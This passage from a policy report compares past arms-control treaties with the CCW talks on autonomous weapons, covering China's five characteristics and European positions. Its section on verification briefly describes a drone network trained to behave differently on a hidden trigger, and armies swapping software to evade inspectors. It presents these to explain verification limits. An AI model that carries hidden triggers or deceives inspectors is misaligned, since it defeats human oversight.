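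Lasers that dazzle people temporarily are also legal, as are lasers that attack optical equipment. The exemption for optics is more troubling because, while a laser aimed at a camera destroys only a sensor, one aimed at binoculars passes through the glass into the user's eyes. The protocol excuses such an injury only if it is "incidental", and Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could call it that. Peters is less reassured, and reports that a US Army lawyer soon concluded that the protocol covered only mass blinding, not the blinding of individual soldiers. Perry rejected that reading in 1996. The European Parliament welcomed the protocol but complained of "loopholes".

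Still, the Europeans did not have to give up their principles to accept the ban, since it does not authorise deliberate blinding and any government may adopt stricter rules. Mines Action Canada argues that the narrow wording won over the major military powers, because they could accept a ban on aiming at eyes once they knew they could keep their rangefinders.

The protocol entered into force in July 1998. Norinco appears to have withdrawn the ZM-87, and Mines Action Canada reported in 2014 that nobody had used blinding lasers in any conflict. It also claimed that the ban had halted Chinese development, which is doubtful. In December 2015 the PLA's own newspaper wrote that China had been updating its "home-made blinding laser weapons", according to CCAS's *CHINA-INTERNAL*, and the *Global Times* pictured four models. These guns may be lawful. Popular Science's *Chinese Soldiers Have Laser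 Guns* notes that lasers may still be used against the sensors on vehicles, aircraft and robots, and RSIS (2018), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the guns as dazzling soldiers or their electronic devices. Whether a gun breaks the protocol depends on what its engineers designed it to do, and other states have no right to inspect the engineers' files.

The protocol offers little when two governments disagree about the facts, as an incident in July 2025 showed. Germany accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at a German surveillance aircraft that was helping an EU mission protect shipping in the Red Sea. The crew broke off the flight and landed in Djibouti. Reuters' *Germany accuses China of laser targeting aircraft in EU mission* (2025) quotes Beijing's reply that the account was "totally inconsistent with the facts known by the Chinese side". Bloomberg's *China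 Challenges German Claim Warship Laser-Targeted Plane* (2025) reports Germany's response that it had carried out a detailed investigation. Naharnet's *Berlin says China targeted German plane with laser over Red Sea* says it was unclear at the time whether the laser was a weapon or part of a guidance system. Even if Germany's account is correct, the ship may not have broken Protocol IV, which does not ban rangefinders or temporary dazzlers.

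In June 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on dangerous military activities in peacetime, which covered harmful uses of lasers. Peters counts four more laser incidents between Soviet ships and American aircraft that autumn, before the agreement took effect in January 1990. A similar understanding between European navies and the PLA about how drones operate near each other's ships would be a confidence-building measure, and would not require anyone to decide what a drone was designed for.

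The laser ban shows that China can join a consensus to give up a weapon before armies use it widely, even while a Chinese company is selling it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a ban on autonomous weapon systems that target people, which the ICRC already wants and which resembles the limit in the European Defence Fund. But few officers thought they needed to blind anyone, whereas the PLA has made AI central to its plans. Violations could also be harder to prove. A doctor who examines a burned retina may be able to tell that a laser caused the injury, but a person killed by a drone has the same wounds whether or not an operator approved the attack.

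### Landmines: a treaty without China

The main task of the conference that banned blinding lasers was to strengthen the CCW's rules on landmines, but SIPRI records that governments could not agree. They eventually adopted modest new restrictions in May 1996. Campaigners wanted a complete ban, but the consensus rule allowed states that relied on mines to block one.

Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, therefore took the issue elsewhere. In October 1996 he invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. European states did much of the work. Austria wrote the draft, and Norway hosted the final negotiations in Oslo, where delegations could decide by a two-thirds vote if they could not agree. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). China, Russia and the United States did not sign.

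Members of the Mine Ban Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, and they cannot attach reservations. Each government reports every year on its stocks and minefields. Members can ask one another for explanations and send a fact-finding mission, but in practice they rely heavily on campaigners, who publish a survey of every country, the *Landmine Monitor*.

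China had more at stake with landmines than with lasers. Campaigners once estimated that the PLA held about 110 million mines, the largest stock in the world. A Chinese official later put the figure at under five million, but China has not joined the Ottawa treaty, so it has never had to prove either number. Its government has argued that a country with long land borders needs mines for self-defence, and that rules should balance humanitarian concerns against military needs. It used nearly the same wording about autonomous weapons in 2022. China has accepted the CCW's milder rules, which restrict mines without banning them, and has voted for UN resolutions that support the Ottawa treaty.

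The landmine treaty achieved a great deal among its members. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million mines. The number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

The Mine Ban Treaty's influence on countries outside it is harder to establish. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes a long period of American restraint, with no new production, no transfers until 2024 and a single use, in Afghanistan in 2002. This suggests that a norm against mines influenced the United States, though its export moratorium dates from 1992, before the treaty, and so cannot have been a response to it. The United States has also relaxed its restraint. It sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled the geographical limits on using them. Landmine Monitor (2025) lists India,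 Myanmar, Russia and South Korea as the non-members that appear to be keeping up active production. China's absence from that list is encouraging but does not prove that it has stopped permanently. Russia, the non-member that mattered most to Europe, has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, so any stigma the treaty created did not prevent their use there.

### Five European withdrawals

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania declared that they "unanimously recommend withdrawing" from the treaty, a statement that Euronews' *Poland and Baltic states want to exit landmine treaty* links to Russia's growing military threat. Finland followed in April. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a government submits its papers. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) gives the dates of submission, from which the dates of departure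 follow:

| Country | Submitted | Left the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five had joined late, between 2003 and 2012, and all five border Russia. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by Sweden's defence research agency (FOI), examines Finland's decision and finds several causes, including political changes in Finland and the United States. It gives most weight to what the Finns learned from the war in Ukraine about Russian strategy and tactics. Finland had destroyed about a million mines by 2015 and now plans to start making them again (Newdick, 2026, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*). Lithuania and Poland also plan to produce mines.

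The decision has caused trouble among allies. Sweden remains in the treaty and interprets it strictly, but its army is supposed to fight alongside Finland's. FOI expects the two countries will need to work out quickly how Swedish units can operate with an army that lays mines.

Human Rights Watch argued in *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) that the five were putting civilians at risk unnecessarily. The remaining members expressed "regret" when they met in Geneva in December 2025. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Members were firmer with Ukraine, which had announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during the war. They replied that the treaty allows no suspension, and a country at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends. The treaty still has 162 members.

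People who want to regulate autonomous weapons without waiting for consensus often cite the Ottawa landmine treaty. It does show that governments that agree can write a strict treaty quickly, without weakening it to win over others. A European treaty of this kind would not compromise on principle. But it would not bind the PLA, and European armies might have to follow it while facing opponents who did not. The five withdrawals from the Ottawa treaty suggest that some European governments would eventually refuse to keep to it.

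China could not have prevented those withdrawals by joining, because Finland and Poland were worried about Russia. The same may be true of AI. If Russia fields drones that hunt soldiers without an operator, governments on its border will want their own, whatever China has signed. An agreement with China could still reduce the danger of an accident at sea, but it would probably not settle how much autonomy European governments think their weapons need on land.

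A ban on mines is also easier to keep than a ban on software. An army that gives up mines has to destroy them, whereas one that gave up autonomous attack could restore it with a software update. To get its mines back, Finland needed an act of parliament, six months' notice of withdrawal and a factory. The campaign against mines was also powerful because farmers and children stepped on them years after a war. When an AI decision-support system wrongly selects people as targets, they die in what looks like an ordinary air strike, and their families may never learn that software was involved.

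### Chemical weapons: China and the inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, storage and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. Governments negotiated for more than a decade before Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian troops and Kurdish villagers in the 1980s, and then the end of the Cold War, made agreement possible. European governments had a direct interest, since much of the gas would have fallen on Europe if the two blocs had fought there. A German diplomat chaired the last year of negotiations. The convention entered into force in April 1997, days after China ratified it.

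China had unusual reasons to join the convention. Japan's army had used gas in China in the 1930s and 1940s and left large numbers of chemical shells behind. The convention requires the country that abandoned such weapons to pay for their destruction, and Japanese teams have been digging up and destroying the shells for years. China also had a growing chemical industry, and members restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members. But Chinese negotiators feared that rivals would use inspections to pry into unrelated secrets. They gained a grievance to cite in 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran and a search in a Saudi port found none.

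China joined all the same. It declared former production sites and no stockpile, and it has since hosted hundreds of inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is based in The Hague. A routine visit to a factory that handles chemicals one or two steps away from a weapon goes roughly as follows:

1. **Declaration.** Each year the government tells the OPCW which plants make, process or consume listed chemicals above a set quantity, and for what purpose.
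2. **Notice.** The OPCW chooses a plant and tells the government at least 48 hours before its team arrives there.
3. **Briefing.** Local officials check the inspectors' equipment. Plant managers then describe the site and its safety rules, and the two sides agree a plan for the visit.
4. **Comparison.** The inspectors walk through the plant. They compare its reactors, pipes and tanks with the declaration, and its purchase and production records with what is in the stores.
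5. **Sampling.** If they ask for a sample, plant staff can draw it while they watch. An instrument separates the chemicals in it and compares each one with a library of known substances. Inspectors can set it to report only whether a listed chemical is present, which protects the company's recipes.
6. **Report.** The team gives its preliminary findings to the host within a day. If a doubt remains, the OPCW asks the government to explain, and member states can take up a serious case and refer it to the United Nations.

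Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The host cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within twelve hours to call the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Under a procedure called managed access, the host may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers. No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because none wants to accuse another and find nothing, as happened with the *Yinhe*.

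Inspectors confirmed in 2023 that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, but that did not rule out undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up a large arsenal, yet OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. China supported the dismantling of Syria's programme, but Meier and Staack report that it has sided with Russia against modernising the convention and opposes efforts to identify who carried out chemical attacks. Europeans committed to accountability would meet the same resistance in any treaty on AI that included investigations of particular attacks.

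In *China-Europe cooperation on arms control, disarmament, and non-proliferation*, Bauer and Wu (2026), a European and a Chinese researcher, count the Chemical Weapons Convention and the OPCW among the "solid pillars" of arms control, which seems fair. The convention is also the best evidence that Beijing will let foreign inspectors into Chinese factories, provided that everyone else accepts the same rules and hosts can protect their secrets. Inspections would be difficult for AI because of what the inspectors would have to examine.

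### Why inspecting software is harder

Chemical inspectors already deal with dual-use technology. An ingredient of mustard gas is also used to make ink, so the Chemical Weapons Convention sets quantity thresholds. A few kilograms in a laboratory matter less than tonnes in a tank, and tonnes require deliveries, pipes and ventilation that inspectors can look for. Software has no equivalent quantity, because one copy of a program that recognises people is enough to equip every drone in an army.

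Suppose Europe and China agreed that no drone may attack a person until an operator has approved that target. Inspectors could test twenty drones from a depot and find that all of them wait for approval. This would show only how those twenty drones behaved that day. The army may keep a second version of the program elsewhere, one that attacks without approval, and could load it onto thousands of drones the night before a war.

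A cryptographic hash would help a little. This is a short code, calculated from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could record the hash of the approved program and later check that a drone still carried that program. But they would be relying on the drone's own report of what it was running, which could be false, and they could check only the drones the army chose to show them.

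Inspectors could not settle the question by reading the program either. Most modern drones recognise objects using a neural network, a kind of software that stores what it has learned in millions of numbers. No human wrote these numbers, and an inspector cannot simply read through them. Developers could train the network to wait for approval except when it received a particular signal, and a tester who did not know the signal might never trigger the exception. Ordinary code can cause the same problem, because a single line determines whether a drone flies home or continues its attack when jamming cuts its link.

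Secrecy would also make military AI harder to inspect than chemical plants. A chemical sample can show that a nerve agent is absent without revealing how the plant makes its pesticide. But an inspector who studied targeting software closely enough to judge it would also learn which objects it misclassifies as tanks, and so how to deceive it. Neither the PLA nor a European army is likely to reveal that. The chemical convention allows the hosts of an inspection to log off their computers, whose contents an AI inspector would need to see.

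A ban on all military AI would be no easier to check, because armies and companies use much of the same software for maintenance and logistics. AI decision-support systems are probably the hardest to check, because they run on ordinary servers and inspectors can't see how carefully an officer weighs a recommendation.

### Proposals for verifying limits on military AI

Some researchers would check attacks instead of programs. In 2013 two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposed that armies keep a sealed record of every use of a remotely operated weapon, including what the operator saw and ordered. The army would keep the record and send only the record's hash to an international body. If another state later alleged that a machine had chosen its own target, investigators could ask for the record and use the hash to check whether anyone had edited the record since the attack.

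This protects secrets well, because almost every record would stay closed. It would also serve the European commitment to accountability, since each record would identify a person. But an army could fabricate a record before sealing it, or fail to record an attack, and somebody would have to notice that the record was missing. A record can also show that an operator pressed a button without showing that the operator had time to think. China might well oppose letting an international body open the records, given its position on chemical attacks.

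Matthew Mittelsteadt suggested another approach in *AI Verification*, a paper published by CSET in 2021. Inspectors would examine the connections through which an AI system could command other parts of a weapon, rather than the AI itself. If no circuit runs from the targeting computer to the trigger, the program cannot fire the weapon, however capable it is. Seals could reveal later tampering. This might work for a large system that its owner keeps for decades, such as an air-defence battery. It works poorly for a cheap drone, because the drone uses the same computer for targeting and steering, and can attack by flying into its target.

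Newer proposals concern the chips on which companies train and run large AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six ways to check what a data centre is doing, including security features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Much of the technology still needs development. The methods are meant for computing that uses thousands of advanced chips, so they could perhaps show whether an army was training a very large model for planning or intelligence. They would not detect a drone running an already trained program on one small processor.

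Governments could also limit things that inspectors can count or measure, such as the number of launchers on a ship or the size of a warhead. China and the European states have accepted physical limits like these in other treaties. They would reduce the damage a malfunctioning swarm could do, but, as with Patriot launchers, inspections of this kind would not show whether humans control the weapons.

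Bauer and Wu list new technology for verification among ten areas where China and the EU could work together, but they do not propose a method. Meier and Staack more specifically propose that European and Chinese experts research nuclear verification together, partly to encourage China to return to the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, in which governments work out how to confirm that a country has dismantled a warhead without learning how it was built. Inspectors of military AI would face a similar problem. European and Chinese engineers could start on it with an exercise in which one team tries to break a made-up rule about human approval and the other tries to catch it. If they used a commercial drone, neither army would have to show the other anything it uses.

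## The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 but have not yet written a rule that inspectors could check. At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held from 16 to 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend two more years on an "instrument" that may not be legally binding. Russia and the United States did most to weaken that decision. According to press reports, China was willing to accept a new protocol, the CCW's name for an additional treaty. How much China's willingness matters depends on which weapons it would let a protocol ban.

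### The first talks and the eleven principles

The CCW's members took up the subject in 2013 and held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016. According to SIPRI, a group of governmental experts has led the talks since 2017. Any member can send a delegation.

By 2018 European countries disagreed about whether to negotiate a binding treaty. Austria proposed doing so, together with Brazil and Chile, while France and Germany preferred a political declaration. In April 2018 China told the group that it wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development.

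In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles. They agreed that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that states must check whether new weapons are legal, and that humans remain responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principles are not legally binding and do not ban any specific weapon, which is probably why both Austria and Russia could accept them.

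In 2022, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed a two-tier approach that would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate all other lethal weapons with autonomous functions. China submitted its own proposal to divide autonomous weapons into two groups the same year.

### China's five characteristics

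China had first listed the characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon in a paper of April 2018:

1. **Lethality.** The weapon carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
2. **Full autonomy.** No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. **No way to terminate it.** Once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate effect.** It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation and the target.
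5. **Self-evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what people expected.

In 2018 China defined lethal autonomous weapons by these five characteristics, so a weapon that lacked any of them was outside the subject. Its 2022 working paper kept the list but applied it only to "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. The paper called other autonomous weapons "acceptable" if they always remain under human control, if people can suspend them at any time, and if they comply with humanitarian law. China now accepted that there was a second group of weapons to discuss.

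China's contributions through 2025 list the same five characteristics, according to *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a commentary by Gerald Mako of Cambridge University published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point. Mako objects that the characteristics are cumulative, meaning China would prohibit a weapon only if it had all five at once. An engineer can take a drone out of the banned group by adding an off switch, or by locking its software before launch so that it cannot learn in flight. A simple anti-personnel mine has four of the five characteristics, since it can kill, acts without anyone's intervention, cannot be called off and injures whoever steps on it. But it does not learn, so it would not be unacceptable by this test.

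The few weapons left would mostly be illegal already, because the laws of war prohibit weapons that strike civilians and soldiers without distinction. Hardly any army would want one either, since a machine that nobody can stop and that attacks regardless of the target would endanger the army using it as much as the enemy.

China wrote that unacceptable weapons "should include but not be limited to" the five characteristics, which could mean that it would consider banning other weapons too. Taken literally, though, the phrase means that a weapon would need further characteristics beyond the five to be banned, which would make the ban even narrower. There is also a case for banning the worst weapons first and arguing about the rest later, as governments did with blinding lasers. But blinding lasers already existed when Protocol IV banned them, whereas no government has announced a weapon with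 all five of China's characteristics.

China also attaches a condition to its support for a binding instrument. Mako quotes a 2024 Chinese statement that supports one "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states agree on definitions and scope. China repeated the condition in October 2025. Because CCW states agree on definitions by consensus, China can decide for itself when the conditions are ripe.

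### One drone, judged by both tests

Suppose an army launches a loitering drone over a stretch of road. The drone carries a warhead, searches for vehicles that match a stored profile, chooses one and dives at it. Nobody approves the target, but an operator can call the drone back until the last few seconds.

Under China's test, the drone is lethal. A human can intervene during the task, so the drone is not fully autonomous in China's sense and can be terminated. It looks for one type of vehicle, so it isn't indiscriminate by design. Its software does not change in flight. It therefore has one of the test's five characteristics and is acceptable if the army uses it lawfully.

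The two-tier approach would allow this drone too. Europeans who support the approach would place it in the second tier, where the army would have to meet conditions before each launch, such as the ICRC's limits on target, duration and area. The two tests differ more when the drone changes:

| The drone | China's five characteristics | Two-tier approach |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts vehicles, and an operator can recall it | One of five. Acceptable if people can suspend it at any time and it complies with the law. | Legal, with limits on target, area and duration. |
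| The same drone after jamming cuts its link | Up to three of five, so not unacceptable. But nobody can suspend it, so it does not meet China's description of an acceptable weapon either. | Depends on whether the limits set before launch still hold. |
| Hunts people, and an operator can recall it | One of five, as before. | The ICRC would ban it. Many European governments would ask about the context. |
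| Keeps learning in flight, so that its user cannot predict what it will attack | Two of five, if an operator can recall it. | Banned in the ICRC's version, and hard to defend in any other. |

A jammed drone falls between China's two groups, and China has not explained what should happen to such weapons. Read strictly, its wording on suspension would rule out drones like the German HX-2 once they lose their link to the operator. European governments that complain that China's ban is too narrow might therefore not want China to widen it in every respect.

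The Europeans' first tier is also fairly narrow, because somebody usually decides to launch a weapon, so few weapons are "completely" outside human control. The European approach is stricter mainly because its second tier requires armies to accept specific limits on weapons they own.

### The experts' text

In 2023 the CCW's members gave the experts three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, collected proposals in a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on.

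Negotiators spent much of 2025 debating single words. According to Bruun and colleagues, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal" in the description of the weapons because the word is in the group's title. Most other states wanted to delete it. They argued that whether a weapon kills depends on how an army uses it, and that the word could exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy objects. As a compromise, the ICRC suggested keeping the word and adding that a system is not excluded just because some uses of it cause no deaths.

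States also disagreed about whether a weapon must identify, select and engage a target by itself to count as autonomous, or only select and engage it. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to require all three, partly to keep guided missiles out of the talks. Others, including the United Kingdom and Switzerland, thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could exclude too many weapons.

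The number of states that declared themselves ready for negotiations rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 during the March 2026 session, when a group of African states joined them, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF. The chair, In den Bosch, was less hopeful, telling reporters that even non-binding elements were hard to agree on and that some countries might pursue "a breakaway treaty elsewhere" if the CCW failed (Al-Monitor (2026)).

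The experts' final week ended on 4 September 2026. That day Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that diplomats doubted there would be an agreement. The group adopted a report overnight, after deep cuts to the text. Following an investigation, the *Washington Post* attributed the removal of several safeguards to American and Russian representatives, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026).

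At a preparatory meeting the following week, other delegations described what had been cut from the text, according to the UN's automatic transcripts (*Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Ireland and Brazil regretted that the text no longer required autonomous weapons to be reliable and predictable, or their use to be traceable. Ireland also regretted the loss of passages on ethics and on a new legal review after a weapon is modified. Norway had wanted a human to authorise any significant change to a weapon's mission or targets. The ICRC said that bans on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people had broad support but were left out of the text.

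The remaining text still had some value. The experts agreed for the first time on a working description of lethal autonomous weapons. They also agreed that control and human judgement are necessary to comply with the law, and that machines cannot take over accountability. Italy noted that humans may exercise this control "directly or indirectly", so an officer who only sets a drone's search area could claim to have exercised it. France, Spain and India said that the text followed the two-tier approach, while Cuba complained that the approach was gone. China welcomed the report and praised the chair.

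### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The review conference now had to decide what to do with these elements. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had called for a new protocol, and its delegate said at the September meeting that the experts' mandate was finished. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding treaty, which they wanted to complete within a year. Another proposal would have given states until 2028 to negotiate a binding protocol.

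Russia complained in September that observers, which include the European Union, used the meetings to make political accusations against member states, and argued that the rules gave observers no automatic right to speak. On the eve of the conference, Løvold (2026) predicted in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that a quarrel over when the EU could speak might delay everything else. The quarrel did disrupt the opening day, 16 November (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Russia also objected to the agenda. To get round Russia's veto, delegates continued in closed informal meetings, without the EU.

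By the middle of the week the majority looked comfortable. The campaign coalition behind Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments that favoured a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the CCW has 128 members, and each of them can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of what followed. (Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but quotes the successive drafts.)

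| When | What states would have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" either a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments", with every option in square brackets, the sign that states have not agreed. |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate". |
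| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". |

Russia reportedly refused the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" even after the majority had given up on a promise of binding law. Its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. In September Russia had told the other members that existing law was enough, that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful to civilians, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Its diplomats had argued earlier that experts first needed to work out in more detail how existing law applies,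 and that states could meanwhile share information about their own practice.

Negotiators announced the deal at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday. The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Switzerland, which presided over the talks, called this a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, while campaigners complained of a "watered-down mandate".

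The mandate is weak, but the two words that disappointed campaigners most, "elaborate" and "instrument", do not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, at Russia's suggestion, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. The CCW's Protocol V on clearing unexploded munitions, adopted in 2003, came from a mandate to negotiate "an instrument", without specifying its legal force. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) repeats a claim from the *Guardian* that the CCW has made no new law on weapons for thirty years, but this overlooks Protocol V. The new mandate is also slightly stronger than the old one, because it lets the experts write the instrument itself rather than only list elements for it.

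In the meantime, the decision obliges governments to do little except keep talking. They have accepted no limit on any weapon, so there is nothing to verify. European states did not give up a principle, because the mandate does not stop them from making stricter rules or starting a treaty elsewhere. But they lost time while their own armies are buying more autonomous systems each year.

### Where the European governments stood

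Press reports differ on the positions of Europe's larger powers. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a digest of the *Guardian*'s story, says that the United Kingdom, France, Germany and the United States all resisted being bound. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, relays a more detailed Politico report, in which two EU diplomats said the United Kingdom was among the countries that resisted binding rules, along with the United States, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

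The governments' own statements in September fit Politico's version better:

- **France** said that the next mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations of a future instrument". It added at once that views differed and that it would help to find a mandate everyone could accept. It did not say that the instrument had to be binding.
- **Germany** looked forward to discussing the next mandate and to deeper work on "a meaningful instrument". It mentioned neither negotiations nor legal force, although it had joined the 2025 statement in favour of moving towards negotiations.
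- **The United Kingdom** wanted a new mandate that would preserve the consensus and "command broad support". It did not ask for negotiations, and it had not joined the 2025 statement.

France and Germany favoured writing an instrument but left open whether it should be binding. They can be said to have resisted being bound only in the sense that they did not insist on a treaty. They did not side with Washington against negotiations. The British position was closer to the American one.

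Austria and Ireland were much blunter, and both wanted a new protocol. Austria told the same meeting that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues", and Ireland said that merely extending the old mandate would run counter to the needs of the moment. Belgium joined the seven states that campaigned for a treaty, but it had also written a paper with France, Germany and Singapore that set out the options without recommending any.

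Norway and Switzerland, which are outside the EU, took middle positions that may be useful in 2027. Norway wanted negotiations that aimed at a binding instrument but could also produce practical guidelines. Switzerland also aimed for a binding instrument and was open to combining legally and politically binding parts. France's hybrid document could fit either position. Italy, Spain and Sweden praised the experts' report and asked for progress without demanding a treaty.

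In the final hours Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Brazil softened their demands. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they did so because they feared leaving with nothing. Russia would have blocked a united Europe too, so European disagreement did not cause the failure. But it does affect any approach to China, because European states held at least three different positions in November, and the EU, whose task is to bring them together, was not in the room.

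### What China said, and what it would cost China

China spoke on the first two days of the September meeting. On the first day, according to the United Nations transcript, its delegate favoured new rules for new and emerging technologies and wanted states to address security and humanitarian concerns "in a balanced way". On the second, China supported the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention" and expected the conference to reach "a mutually acceptable mandate" by consensus, based on the experts' report.

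China sounded more open to new law than Russia, which saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. But China did not use the words "protocol" or "binding" in either statement, nor did it ask for a mandate to negotiate. Almost any mandate could be "mutually acceptable", including the one Russia finally allowed.

The reports that China would have accepted a protocol in November are nevertheless plausible. China has said since 2018 that it wants a protocol in principle. The EU diplomats did not name it among the governments resisting binding rules, and Løvold, describing the last night, blames Russia and the United States without mentioning China. China also went along with the experts' report in September, including its passages on human judgement and control. There is no public evidence that China would have blocked the deal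 alone if Russia and the United States had given way.

Those who see China as a possible partner can also point to a change in its position. In 2018 its definition left most autonomous weapons out of the discussion, but by 2022 it had put them in a second group with conditions attached. China also has an interest in the CCW's success because it regards the convention as the right place to regulate military technology, and because a treaty written elsewhere might be stricter and reflect fewer of its wishes.

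Sceptics reply that none of this has required China to give anything up. The ban it prefers would not cover any weapon that the PLA is known to want. Russia and the United States were certain to object to a strong mandate, so China could appear reasonable without having to accept one. It also abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in December 2025, even though a vote in favour would not have bound it. Mako expects China to keep repeating its familiar themes while protecting room for the PLA's plans.

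The sceptics have the stronger argument so far, mainly because of China's definition. If China wanted a protocol with practical effects, it could have said on several occasions since 2022 that one or two of its five characteristics are enough for a ban. But the sceptics are relying on what China has not done, and nobody has yet made it choose whether to accept a broader ban. China may also sincerely want a protocol precisely because the one it has in mind would require little of it. European diplomats could work with that motive, provided that they did not adopt the Chinese definition in return for China's support.

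A protocol that banned only weapons with all five characteristics would be nearly useless, but it would not in itself breach European commitments. Europeans could sign it as long as it left them free to adopt stricter rules, as Protocol IV does. If the protocol also adopted the other half of China's scheme and described every remaining weapon as "acceptable", European governments would be endorsing drones that choose people as targets, provided only that somebody could switch them off. That would conflict with the EU's position that humans make the decisions about lethal force.

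The experts' sessions in 2027 and 2028 offer a way to find out what China would accept. European delegations could propose to ban a weapon for any one of the last three characteristics, instead of all five together:

- *Indiscriminate effect* should be the easiest, since existing law already forbids it.
- *Self-evolution* would come close to the ban on unpredictable weapons that the ICRC wants and that the experts dropped in September. China put the idea on the table itself, so it would find it awkward to argue that such a weapon is harmless if it has an off switch.
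- *No way to terminate it* would be hardest for the Europeans, because a strict version would outlaw drones that keep attacking after jamming cuts their link. They might offer a compromise in which such a drone must shut itself down after a set time or outside a set area.

If China refused all three, the sceptics would have much stronger evidence. If it accepted even just the ban on self-evolving weapons, Russia and the United States could still block the protocol, but they would be opposing both China and most of Europe.

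European states that lose patience have other ways to pursue a treaty. Article 8 of the CCW lets a majority of its members, if they number at least eighteen, call a conference on a new protocol, and Panama and Palestine raised this option in September. Such a conference would probably still seek consensus. A treaty outside the CCW would avoid the Russian veto, as the landmine treaty did, but China has always wanted to keep the subject inside the convention and might well stay away. Singapore told the September meeting that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states most able to build these weapons did not join it.

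## The military AI summits and the UN General Assembly votes

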